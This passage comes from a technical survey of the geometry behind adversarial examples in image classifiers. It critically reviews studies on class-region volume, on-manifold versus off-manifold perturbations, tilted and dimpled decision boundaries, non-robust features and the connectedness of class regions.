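The average λ rose with resolution, whereas it would have to fall towards zero if a class's density stayed bounded. Between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels, it increased from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed (photographs of vegetable seeds), from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 (photographs of 30 dishes), and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB (AI-generated pictures that the classifier has to trace to one of ten image generators).

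With volumes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is informative only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π. For VegSeed at the lowest resolution, this threshold is 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of half the pixel range. The attacks typically needed mean squared changes of only 10^−4 to 10^−6, which correspond to typical changes of 1% to 0.1% of the range.

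Much of this localisation is not specific to individual classes. The box around all ResynthDB images together had a λ of 1.17 at the lowest resolution, compared with 1.28 for the average class. A small volume doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes can each have almost no volume and still lie very close together. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation between real image classes generally intractable to measure.

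Classifiers nevertheless became more vulnerable as resolution increased, as measured by the change per pixel, and the concentration theorems can't explain why. Dimension alone is an unlikely cause, as Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits suggested. Shafahi and colleagues proved that replacing every MNIST pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels multiplies the best achievable ℓ2 robustness by b. They also found CIFAR-10 classifiers far easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged MNIST digits, although the images had almost the same number of dimensions, and attributed the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's photographs.

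The networks themselves may be responsible for their vulnerability to adversarial examples. *First Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) proved that for many standard designs, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient before training grows as the square root of the input dimension. In its experiments, this dependence persisted after both ordinary and robust training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

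### The extra cost of choosing the wrong label

A targeted attack must reach a particular wrong class rather than any wrong class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube argument to targeted attacks by assuming that every class region fills at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube. The target region must then be enlarged by an extra distance of about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) before it comes close to nearly every point. For V₀ = 1/1,000, this is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5 in any dimension. If the change per pixel is fixed, the total distance grows as √n, so the extra distance becomes negligible as n grows. But the theorem also assumes a bounded density, which conflicts with their measurements of λ.

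They then compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the most robust network for each dataset and resolution. The table gives the ratio of the mean squared change needed for 90% success with a targeted attack, averaged over target classes, to that needed with an untargeted attack.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
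| Food-30 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

The ratio fell overall on two datasets but rose overall on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical fluctuations there because the changes were so small. The difference between the two mean squared changes shrank with each increase in resolution on all three datasets.

Much of that decrease comes from dividing by the number of pixels. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, the extra distance for a targeted attack, in total ℓ2 length, fell from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed but rose from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30 and from 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB. Other class regions are therefore not much farther away than the nearest one, but they did not consistently get closer in input space as the dimension increased.

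## Learned image manifolds: splitting perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts

The manifold of real images is unknown, so in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) used a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture, as a substitute. They claimed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that on-manifold ones also exist. They also claimed that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data, whereas robustness to ordinary ones is largely independent of it.

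### A generator in place of the manifold

The generative model has an encoder, which compresses a picture x into a latent code z of ten numbers, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a picture. Varying the code moves the decoded picture over a surface of at most ten dimensions, which is used as an approximation of the manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate model for each class, so that any picture from the "5" decoder should still show a 5.

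Their on-manifold attack changes the code instead of the pixels. It looks for the change ζ that maximises the classifier's loss on the decoded picture,

J(dec(z + ζ), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3

and follows the gradient back through the decoder. The ordinary attack in the same experiments could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two limits are not comparable, because a change of 0.3 in the code can alter some pixels by much more than 0.3. An on-manifold example may therefore lie outside the ball that contains the ordinary ones.

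Three of the four datasets contain real images: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST, and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorts into male and female). Stutz and colleagues built the fourth, FONTS, so they would know its manifold. A program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine the picture exactly, and the program serves as a perfect decoder.

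### How far ordinary adversarial examples are from the manifold

To measure how far adversarial examples on FONTS lay from the manifold, Stutz and colleagues kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the transformation that produced the image closest to the adversarial example. This was almost always the original image. The distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, which means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat subspace through the image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and again found nearly perpendicular perturbations. On-manifold examples lay closer to this subspace.

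But a random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The images have 784 pixels, so a random direction has on average only 50/784 of its squared length inside a 50-dimensional subspace. The distance from the perturbation's end point to the subspace is therefore about 97% of the perturbation's length. For the six dimensions of FONTS, it is 99.6%.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle more directly, using two concentric circles in a plane of a higher-dimensional space. The table gives the share of fast gradient perturbations within 10° of perpendicular to the circle and the share expected for random directions.

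| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the attack's perturbations clearly tend to point off the manifold. At codimension 500, they are slightly less perpendicular to it than random perturbations are. So adversarial perturbations of images do point off the manifold, but this hardly distinguishes them from noise.

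There is also a theoretical reason to expect perturbations perpendicular to the manifold. If training has made the loss constant and close to zero on the manifold near a clean image, the loss gradient there has no component along the manifold. Stutz and colleagues give a short proof. The same assumption rules out on-manifold errors near that image, so any that exist must be farther away or in places where the classifier has learned less well.

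### Why extra dimensions bring the boundary closer

The gradient argument explains the direction of the perturbation but not why it can be so short. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute the short length to codimension, and a linear classifier shows how codimension can have this effect. Suppose all the data lies on the first axis of a space with c other axes, with one class at 1 and the other at −1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input on its axis. The input is always zero on the c other axes, so those weights keep their initial values.

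Let the first weight be 1 and each of the others 0.1 or −0.1. The classifier makes no errors on the data, and the boundary is at a distance of 1 along the manifold. But the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has an ℓ2 length of

1 / √(1 + 0.01c)

This distance is 0.71 for c = 100 and 0.18 for c = 3,071, which is one less than the dimension of CIFAR-10's input space. In the second case, 97% of the perturbation's squared length is off the manifold. Under ℓ∞ the distance is 1/(1 + 0.1c), or about 0.003 for c = 3,071. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also reports that off-manifold perturbations can become arbitrarily small under ℓ∞ as the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows. Training methods that steadily shrink unused weights would weaken the effect in this example.

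Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found a similar decline in real networks. Their circles have radii 1 and 3, so the best boundary is at a distance of 1 from each, whatever the codimension. The networks became steadily easier to fool as they added axes on which all the data is zero. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, correctly labelled nearly all of the same adversarial examples. High codimension therefore makes short adversarial perturbations possible, but only if the classifier also learns a poor boundary.

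Codimension also limits adversarial training, which protects only the balls around training images. If balls centered on a grid of training points cover a flat two-dimensional sheet, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound implies that they fill at most π/(c + 2) of the tube of the same radius around the sheet, where c is the codimension. This limit is 0.6% for c = 500. In their experiments on two parallel sheets, adversarially trained networks still had adversarial examples within the perturbation radius used in training.

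### On-manifold examples and generalisation

Stutz and colleagues count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its true class is still more probable than any other. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and the changes were meaningful. The attack removed the tail of an 8 on EMNIST and the collar of a pullover on Fashion-MNIST, while the ordinary perturbations looked like random noise.

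To test the link with generalisation, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST, but less so on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images resembled real errors less. Training with on-manifold examples reduced the test error substantially on FONTS, but the benefit was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST.

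An on-manifold adversarial example is by definition an error on possible data, and in that sense a failure to generalise. But such errors can be easy to find even when test error is low. Gilmer and colleagues' network trained on the spheres had on-manifold errors even though its estimated error rate was about 10^−11.

The success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed with the test error, except in adversarially trained networks. This is weaker evidence that the two are independent than it seems, because the attack on fully connected networks succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every training size, which would have hidden any trend. On CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also compared the average size of the perturbations, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion. With 1.5 to 2 times as much data, adversarial training matched the accuracy of normal training, which suggests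 that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

### What the generator misses

On datasets other than FONTS, examples are classed as off-manifold partly because the generator cannot produce them. A decoder with ten inputs cannot reproduce every natural variation in handwriting, so a plausible image may lie off its surface. The generator can also produce images that are off the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their on-manifold examples are not strictly on the true manifold, and that most of those for CelebA are not very realistic. A classifier's mistakes on unrealistic faces are weak evidence about its mistakes on photographs.

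The class labels are also uncertain. When Stutz and colleagues trained one generator for all classes, some changes to the latent code turned one character into another, even when the changes were limited to 0.1 instead of 0.3. Training on these examples slightly increased the test error.

The problem persists with newer generators. Some defences add noise to an attacked image and then clean it up with a diffusion model, a generator that works by removing noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the distance between the model's output and the clean image was about four to five times the attack's original budget under ℓ2, and 10 to 26 times under ℓ∞. Part of this distance comes from the random noise, which causes the model to fill in different details, so not all of it is approximation error. But the generator's changes are much larger than the adversarial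 perturbation, so its output is a poor reference point for measuring the perturbation's off-manifold part.

The results on FONTS and the circles avoid these problems, so the claim that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold has good support where the manifold is known. For photographs, the size of a perturbation's on-manifold part remains uncertain.

### How much on-manifold directions explain

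In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked how much of a network's vulnerability comes from on-manifold examples. They first compared an attack on pixels with an attack on a generator's latent code. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Clean images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
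|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| On latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| On both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training against one attack gave little protection against the other, so the two attacks exploit largely different weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues also concluded that on-manifold attacks are stronger, but for ordinary networks their figures support this only on CIFAR-10. The pixel attack reduced accuracy further than the latent attack on both MNIST (3.92% versus 10.74%) and ImageNet (0.00% versus 0.26%). The two attacks' budgets were also in different units, so the comparison depends on how much change the experimenters allowed in the latent code.

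Their second method applies the same ℓ2 limit to both kinds of attack. For each class, they treated the directions in which the training images vary most as on-manifold and those in which the images vary least as off-manifold. An attack confined to the top 500 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 12%. An attack confined to the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted attack reduced it to about 5%.

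Either set of directions is thus enough to fool the network on most images. The first set alone accounts for 92% of the lost accuracy and the second alone for 81%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so there is no single way to divide the vulnerability between the two sets. The top 500 directions also cover more than the manifold, because they span a flat subspace in which most points look nothing like a natural image.

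The results for an adversarially trained network are harder to interpret. The text reports accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% under attacks confined to 1,000 directions, but assigns the lower figure to the bottom directions, which contradicts its conclusion. Both figures are below the 73.22% it gives for an unrestricted attack. A restricted attack cannot lower accuracy more than a fully effective unrestricted one with the same budget, so the budgets probably differed.

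Xiao and colleagues also proved that, for data drawn from Gaussian distributions, ordinary attacks favour the directions in which the data varies least, and that adversarial training therefore neglects the directions in which it varies more. However, the loss in this analysis measures how improbable an input is. A step of length r in a direction with variance λ adds a term proportional to r²/λ, so leaving the manifold raises the loss sharply whether or not the label changes. The attacks therefore favour off-manifold directions largely because of the choice of loss.

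### Slow learning off the manifold

In the linear example above, the off-manifold inputs were always zero and gave the classifier no information. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, consider inputs that vary little but are needed to tell the classes apart. They too define on-manifold directions by high variance and off-manifold directions by low variance.

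Their example is a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Telling these apart requires a low-variance feature, the presence of a beak. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance feature, so it learns the low-variance one slowly. In the theory, which covers logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the number of steps grows with the square of the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the standard deviation of wing length is ten times that of the beak feature, the beak weight takes about 100 times as many steps to converge.

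The loss falls quickly at first, as the classifier learns from wing length, and then slowly. The classifier may soon separate all the training data while its boundary still passes close to some of it. This problem would not arise if wing length alone could separate the classes.

This predicts that robustness should keep improving long after accuracy has levelled off. In the 2024 preprint, Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on clean images for up to 1,000 passes through the data. The loss was close to zero after about ten passes, but accuracy under attack kept rising. It rose faster with a second-order method, which adjusts the step size to each direction, and reached about 80% on MNIST against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with an ordinary optimiser gave about 60% against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with the 47% they cite for adversarial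 training. Networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals between layers, did not improve in this way.

These figures come from projected gradient descent, which needs a useful gradient, so they may overstate how robust the networks are without adversarial training. When the loss is almost exactly zero, its gradient can be too small to guide the attack. Stutz and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner designed a different objective partly for this reason. Longer training might therefore have moved the boundary away, or it might only have made the attack fail. Attacks that do not use the training loss could separate the two explanations.

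The theory may also explain why adversarial training works. Adversarial examples spread the data in every direction, which raises the variance off the manifold and speeds up learning there. Consistent with this, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that creating the training examples in the hidden layers with the lowest intrinsic dimension produced a higher share of off-manifold examples and improved robustness.

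### Adding artificial dimensions to real images

A direct test of off-manifold vulnerability is to add dimensions that are off the manifold by construction. Bai, Wang and colleagues did this in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (February 2026) by inserting constant-value pixels between the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. In the main experiment, they enlarged each image from 32 by 32 to 160 by 160 pixels, so one pixel in 25 came from the original photograph. Any change to an inserted pixel takes the image off the manifold.

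The larger images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. Attacks that could change every pixel by up to 8/255 reduced that accuracy to zero. When Bai and colleagues reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy recovered to an average of 82% across five attacks. They concluded that the vulnerability comes almost entirely from the inserted dimensions.

The experiment shows that these attacks relied on the inserted pixels, but not that the network would be robust without them, because the attacker did not know about the reset. An attacker who did could leave the inserted pixels alone and search for changes to the photograph that work by themselves. Such changes exist for an ordinary ResNet-18, whose accuracy fell to 0.06% with no inserted pixels.

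The ℓ∞ constraint limits each pixel separately, so changing the inserted pixels doesn't reduce how much the photograph's pixels can change. The attacks probably changed the photograph's pixels as well, in ways that fooled the network only in combination with the inserted ones.

The recovery also depended on the spacing of the photograph's pixels. The network's first layer moves its filter across the image two pixels at a time. Resetting the inserted pixels restored accuracy to 82% with a spacing of five, but to only 0.02% with a spacing of two and to between 18% and 59% with spacings of four, six and eight. In the networks with these even spacings, changes to the photograph's own pixels were enough to cause many or nearly all of the errors.

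## Tilted and dimpled boundaries: how the boundary lies beside the image manifold

Most of a typical adversarial perturbation points away from the image manifold, but so does most random noise. Why some of these directions lead so quickly to a wrong label depends on how the decision boundary lies beside the data. Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed that the boundary tilts towards the data. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed that the boundary follows the manifold closely and bends slightly around the images.

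### Tilting along directions of low variance

Tanay and Griffin analysed linear classifiers for two classes. They compared each one with the nearest-centroid classifier, which chooses the class whose average image, or centroid, is closer to the input. The boundary of that classifier crosses the line between the two centroids at its midpoint and at a right angle. For any other linear classifier, the deviation angle δ is the angle between its weight vector and this line. If the boundary still passes through the midpoint, and each centroid is a distance a from the midpoint, the distance from a centroid to the boundary is

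a cos δ

Suppose the centroids are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and each class has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The first axis represents the manifold, and the second is a direction of low variance. The table describes the boundary at different tilts.

| Tilt δ | Distance from the centroid (1, 0) | Nearest boundary point | Error rate |
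|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | (0, 0) | 0.04% |
| 60° | 0.50 | (0.75, −0.43) | 0.04% |
| 80° | 0.17 | (0.97, −0.17) | 0.05% |
| 85° | 0.09 | (0.99, −0.09) | 0.09% |
| 89° | 0.02 | (1.00, −0.02) | 6.1% |

As the boundary tilts, the nearest error moves from midway between the classes to almost directly below the centroid. At 80°, the boundary is six times closer than it was without tilt, and 97% of the perturbation's squared length lies along the second axis, yet the error rate has hardly changed. Accuracy falls only when the boundary is so close that the data's small natural spread along the second axis puts some points on the wrong side. Without that spread, the error rate would stay at 0.04% for every tilt below 90°.

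Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, because a low-variance direction can separate the last few difficult training images. They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s with support vector machines, linear classifiers that maximise the margin. δ was 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. As regularisation weakened further, the weights relied more on low-variance directions and the perturbations began to look like noise. The boundary never tilted along directions in which the digits do not vary at all, since these cannot help to fit the training data.

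They only hypothesised that deep networks behave in the same way. One of their results suggests that ordinary regularisation might not solve the problem. When they rescaled the digits to have equal variance in every direction before training, the classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length about 10^−18 was enough to change a label.

### Clinging and dimpling

Shamir and colleagues start with a flat sheet of images halfway up a three-dimensional box, with red and blue clusters alternating like the squares of a chessboard. The network they trained separated the clusters with a nearly horizontal boundary rather than the vertical walls we might expect. This boundary stayed close to the whole sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. The network labels everything above the boundary "red" and everything below it "blue", so an adversarial version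 of a red image lies a short way below the sheet.

They describe training as two phases. In the fast clinging phase, the boundary moves towards the sheet. Where it starts well above the sheet, the network labels all the nearby images "blue", so only the red images are misclassified, and correcting them pushes the boundary down. Where it starts below, only the blue images are misclassified, and correcting them pushes it up. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary forms shallow bumps that put each cluster on the correct side. The more steeply the network's output changes at right angles to the sheet, the shallower these bumps can be, which would explain why adversarial perturbations are so short.

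Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in a small network trained on points along a line in the plane, and on points in a flat sheet in three dimensions. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. That fits the model, but a boundary that tilted early in training would produce the same curve. The untrained network's boundary was also already close to the images.

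"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" treats tilting as a local view of a dimpled boundary. Between two neighbouring images of opposite classes, a dimpled boundary crosses the manifold at a shallow angle, just as a tilted one does. The two differ farther from the crossing. An image's distance from a flat, tilted boundary grows in proportion to its distance from the crossing, so images deep inside a class are safer, whereas a dimpled boundary stays close to those images too.

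Later measurements by Paiton and colleagues fit the dimpled picture only partly. When there are several classes, Shamir and colleagues expect several boundaries near each image, roughly at right angles to one another. But flat boundaries between ten classes would account for at most nine of the fifty orthogonal directions that Paiton and colleagues found. Shamir and colleagues also argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples and so makes the boundary bend more sharply, whereas Paiton and colleagues found that it flattens the boundary. This evidence is not conclusive, because a dimple curves around its image only in directions along the manifold, and Paiton and colleagues did not measure the curvature in those directions separately.

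### Attacks along the manifold and away from it

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders, encoder-decoder pairs trained to reconstruct their input. The encoders' codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. To find the directions along the manifold near an image, they slightly changed each number in its code, decoded the changed codes, and took the flat subspace spanned by the resulting changes in the image.

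They then ran projected gradient descent three ways: unrestricted, with every step projected onto this subspace, and with every step projected off it. Each attack stopped when the label changed. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distances that Shamir and colleagues report. The last column gives √(n/k), where n is the input dimension and k is the length of the code. This is how many times farther away a flat boundary would be for an attacker confined to k random dimensions.

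| Dataset | Unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Keeping the attack off the manifold barely lengthened the perturbation, while confining it to the manifold made the perturbation about four to six times as long. Shamir and colleagues take this as support for their model. But on MNIST and ImageNet, the increase for the on-manifold attack was smaller than a randomly oriented boundary would produce. Only the CIFAR-10 result suggests a preference for off-manifold directions, and part of that may come from the attack's settings. The paper gives a step length of 1.2 for the on-manifold attack on CIFAR-10, so the attack could overshoot the boundary by a large fraction of the reported perturbation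 length of 1.87.

A separate measurement shows the same pattern. Shamir and colleagues divided the length of each unrestricted perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. The average ratio was 5.59 on CIFAR-10, above the 4.9 expected for random vectors, but below the random value on MNIST (3.68) and ImageNet (5.5). They suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can separate its digits well.

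These distances also cannot tell a dimpled boundary from a tilted one. For any flat boundary, the unrestricted distance d and the two restricted distances satisfy

1/d² = 1/d_on² + 1/d_off²

Inserting the restricted distances from the table gives d = 1.01, 0.30 and 0.150, almost exactly the unrestricted distances. The boundary near an image therefore behaves as if it were flat, which is consistent with both accounts.

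The two kinds of perturbation looked different. On CIFAR-10, an on-manifold attack turned a plane into a "bird" by recolouring it and shortening its wings, whereas the off-manifold attack added faint noise around the plane. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold changes were mostly too small to notice.

### How much depends on the autoencoder

Shamir and colleagues' results may describe the autoencoder's surface rather than the manifold of natural images, a concern that also applies to the results from Stutz and colleagues' generators. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, or about 2, 26 and 260 times the length of the unrestricted perturbations. If the paper's mean squared errors are averages per pixel, they imply smaller distances of 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, but those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet still exceed the length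 of the perturbations. Shamir and colleagues also computed the manifold's directions at the reconstruction and applied them at the original image, where the true directions may differ.

Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that they may count too many or too few directions as on-manifold. They point out that their on-manifold perturbations change features that people recognise. This is good evidence that the included directions are meaningful, but not that the excluded ones are unnatural. Their synthetic data avoids the problem because its manifold is known, but it has only one off-manifold dimension, whereas real images have thousands.

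### Learning from mislabelled adversarial images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues reported an experiment that seems hard to reconcile with either boundary picture. Shamir and colleagues describe a version with two classes, cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network on ordinary pictures of both.
2. Alter each cat picture until the network labels it "guacamole", and each guacamole picture until the network labels it "cat".
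3. Train a new network on the altered pictures alone, using these wrong labels.

Every picture in the new training set that looks like a cat is labeled "guacamole", yet the network trained on it labels a significant fraction of unaltered cat pictures "cat". If a perturbation merely moved a picture off the manifold to a place where labels are arbitrary, the new network should learn nothing about real cats from it. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the class but that people do not notice, and that adversarial perturbations exploit them. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes their evidence as extensive.

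Shamir and colleagues reply with a geometric explanation. Let height 0 be the original manifold, and let a network label everything above its boundary "cat". The table lists the heights at each stage of the experiment.

| Pictures | Original height | First network's boundary | Altered height | New label | Second network's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0 | −ε | −2ε | guacamole | −ε |
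| Guacamole | 0 | ε | 2ε | cat | ε |

Here ε is the depth of a dimple. The second network's boundary must pass above the altered cats and below the altered guacamole. If its dimples are also ε deep, the boundary ends up where the first network's was, so the second network labels the original pictures correctly.

This explanation works only if the second boundary passes within 2ε of the altered pictures. A flat boundary at height 0 would also fit all the training labels, but the original pictures would then lie exactly on it. If the dimples were deeper than 2ε, the network would label the original pictures wrongly. Shamir and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a diagram and do not measure the second network's boundary. The explanation therefore shows that the experiment is compatible with their model, but doesn't confirm the model.

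Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary, and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions and robust features with on-manifold ones, but this match cannot be exact. If the manifold is flat, all natural images have the same value in a strictly off-manifold direction, so that direction cannot help to predict their class. A useful non-robust feature has to vary among natural images. Tanay and Griffin's directions of low but nonzero variance meet this condition, and an autoencoder could easily discard them. Shamir and colleagues leave open why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Transfer would be less surprising if the networks had learned the same features.

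### A proof for data on a flat subspace

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proved that off-manifold vulnerability occurs in a simple setting. The data lies exactly on a linear subspace of codimension c in an n-dimensional input space. The network has m hidden units, and training changes only its first-layer weights. The components of these weights perpendicular to the subspace keep their initial values, as in the earlier linear example with unused axes, and here those values are random.

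If k hidden units are active for a given data point, the network's output has a slope perpendicular to the subspace of at least

√(kc / 2mn)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/16) over the random initial weights. If half the units are active and nearly all dimensions are off the subspace, this is about 0.5. The slope does not shrink as the dimension grows, while the length of a typical input grows as √n.

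A large slope at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope may change along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that changes the label. Its direction is the same for every data point, apart from its sign, so it amounts to a universal perturbation. Its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(n/c)

where N(x) is the network's output and k′ counts the active units that push towards the other label.

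The second theorem also requires c to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²n), which limits a network with CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions to eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. It is at least 45 times the network's output if a quarter of the units count towards k′. The theorem therefore explains how the vulnerability arises and how it scales, but it doesn't predict perturbations as short as those found in practice.

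The proof supports Shamir and colleagues' claim that the output changes steeply off the manifold. They write that networks develop large perpendicular gradients to help training, but in the proof these gradients come from weights left over from initialisation. Starting with smaller weights, or using regularisation that shrinks unused ones, reduces the slope. This explanation also fits Tanay and Griffin's finding that the boundary of a support vector machine, which has no such leftover weights, does not tilt along completely flat directions.

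Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted and off-subspace attacks, but left it almost unchanged for attacks within the subspace. Real images do not lie exactly on such a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the remaining directions still contain some variance, so training changes the weights in those directions too. It is an open problem whether the result extends to curved manifolds.

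### How much boundary lies near the data

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured how much of the boundary lies near training images. The "volume" in the title is the high-dimensional counterpart of surface area. The points within a small distance ε of a surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area, so the share of random points in a region that lie this close to the boundary indicates how much boundary the region contains. For each measurement, they drew 100,000 points and counted those whose label the fast gradient sign method could change with an ℓ∞ step of at most ε, where ε was usually between 0.0003 and 0.003.

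They sampled small cubes around training images and around points where the straight line between two training images of different classes crosses the boundary. They compared networks trained with different rates of dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off units during training, with ten networks at each rate.

For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the amount of decision boundary near training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The exception was one MNIST series, in which the amount of boundary kept falling and accuracy kept rising up to the highest dropout rate. In the regions between classes, the amount of boundary generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

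The results for convolutional networks agree loosely with Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting brings the boundary closer to the data. They do not test tilting or dimpling, because Burfitt and colleagues did not distinguish directions along the manifold from directions away from it. Their random points also miss most nearby boundaries. In the MNIST cubes, a random point typically moves only about 0.12 towards a flat boundary, while the average distance to the boundary in Shamir and colleagues' MNIST network was 1.01. The measured volume therefore mainly reflects images unusually close to a boundary.

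## Paths and loops inside class regions: are the regions connected and free of holes?

A decision boundary that runs close to the data might cut each class region into many small pieces, or it might separate a few large regions that lie side by side. The amount of boundary near an image does not distinguish the two cases, so several groups have tried to construct paths and surfaces inside class regions. A region is path-connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays inside it. It is simply connected if, in addition, every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region.

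### Building a path between two images

Fawzi and colleagues, whose 2017 paper also contains the curvature measurements described earlier, asked whether deep networks create one large region per class or shatter each class into small pieces around the data. They extended the work in 2018 (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*). Their method starts with two images that have the same predicted label:

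1. Take the midpoint of the straight line between the images. If the network gives it another label, find the smallest change that restores the wanted label, and apply it.
2. Sample the two straight segments that join the images to this midpoint. If every sample has the wanted label, the path is complete.
3. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on each of the two segments.

The samples were very dense, with a spacing of about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images.

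The main tests used the ImageNet network CaffeNet and three kinds of image pair, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. Every pair included an ordinary photograph. The second image was another photograph with the same predicted label, a photograph of something else that an attack had altered to get that label, or random noise altered in the same way. The method found a path between the two images in every pair, and results on GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were similar.

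The paths had about 10 intermediate points on average and were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. We can work out how small the detours must have been. If the images are a distance L apart, the shortest path through a point at height h above the line has length

2√(L²/4 + h²) ≈ L(1 + 2h²/L²)

An excess of 0.01% therefore allows h to be at most about 0.7% of L.

Detours this small are possible because networks are easy to attack. Pushing the midpoint back into the region is a targeted attack on the midpoint. Some of the connectedness may therefore be a by-product of this vulnerability, since a network robust to all small changes would not have these detours.

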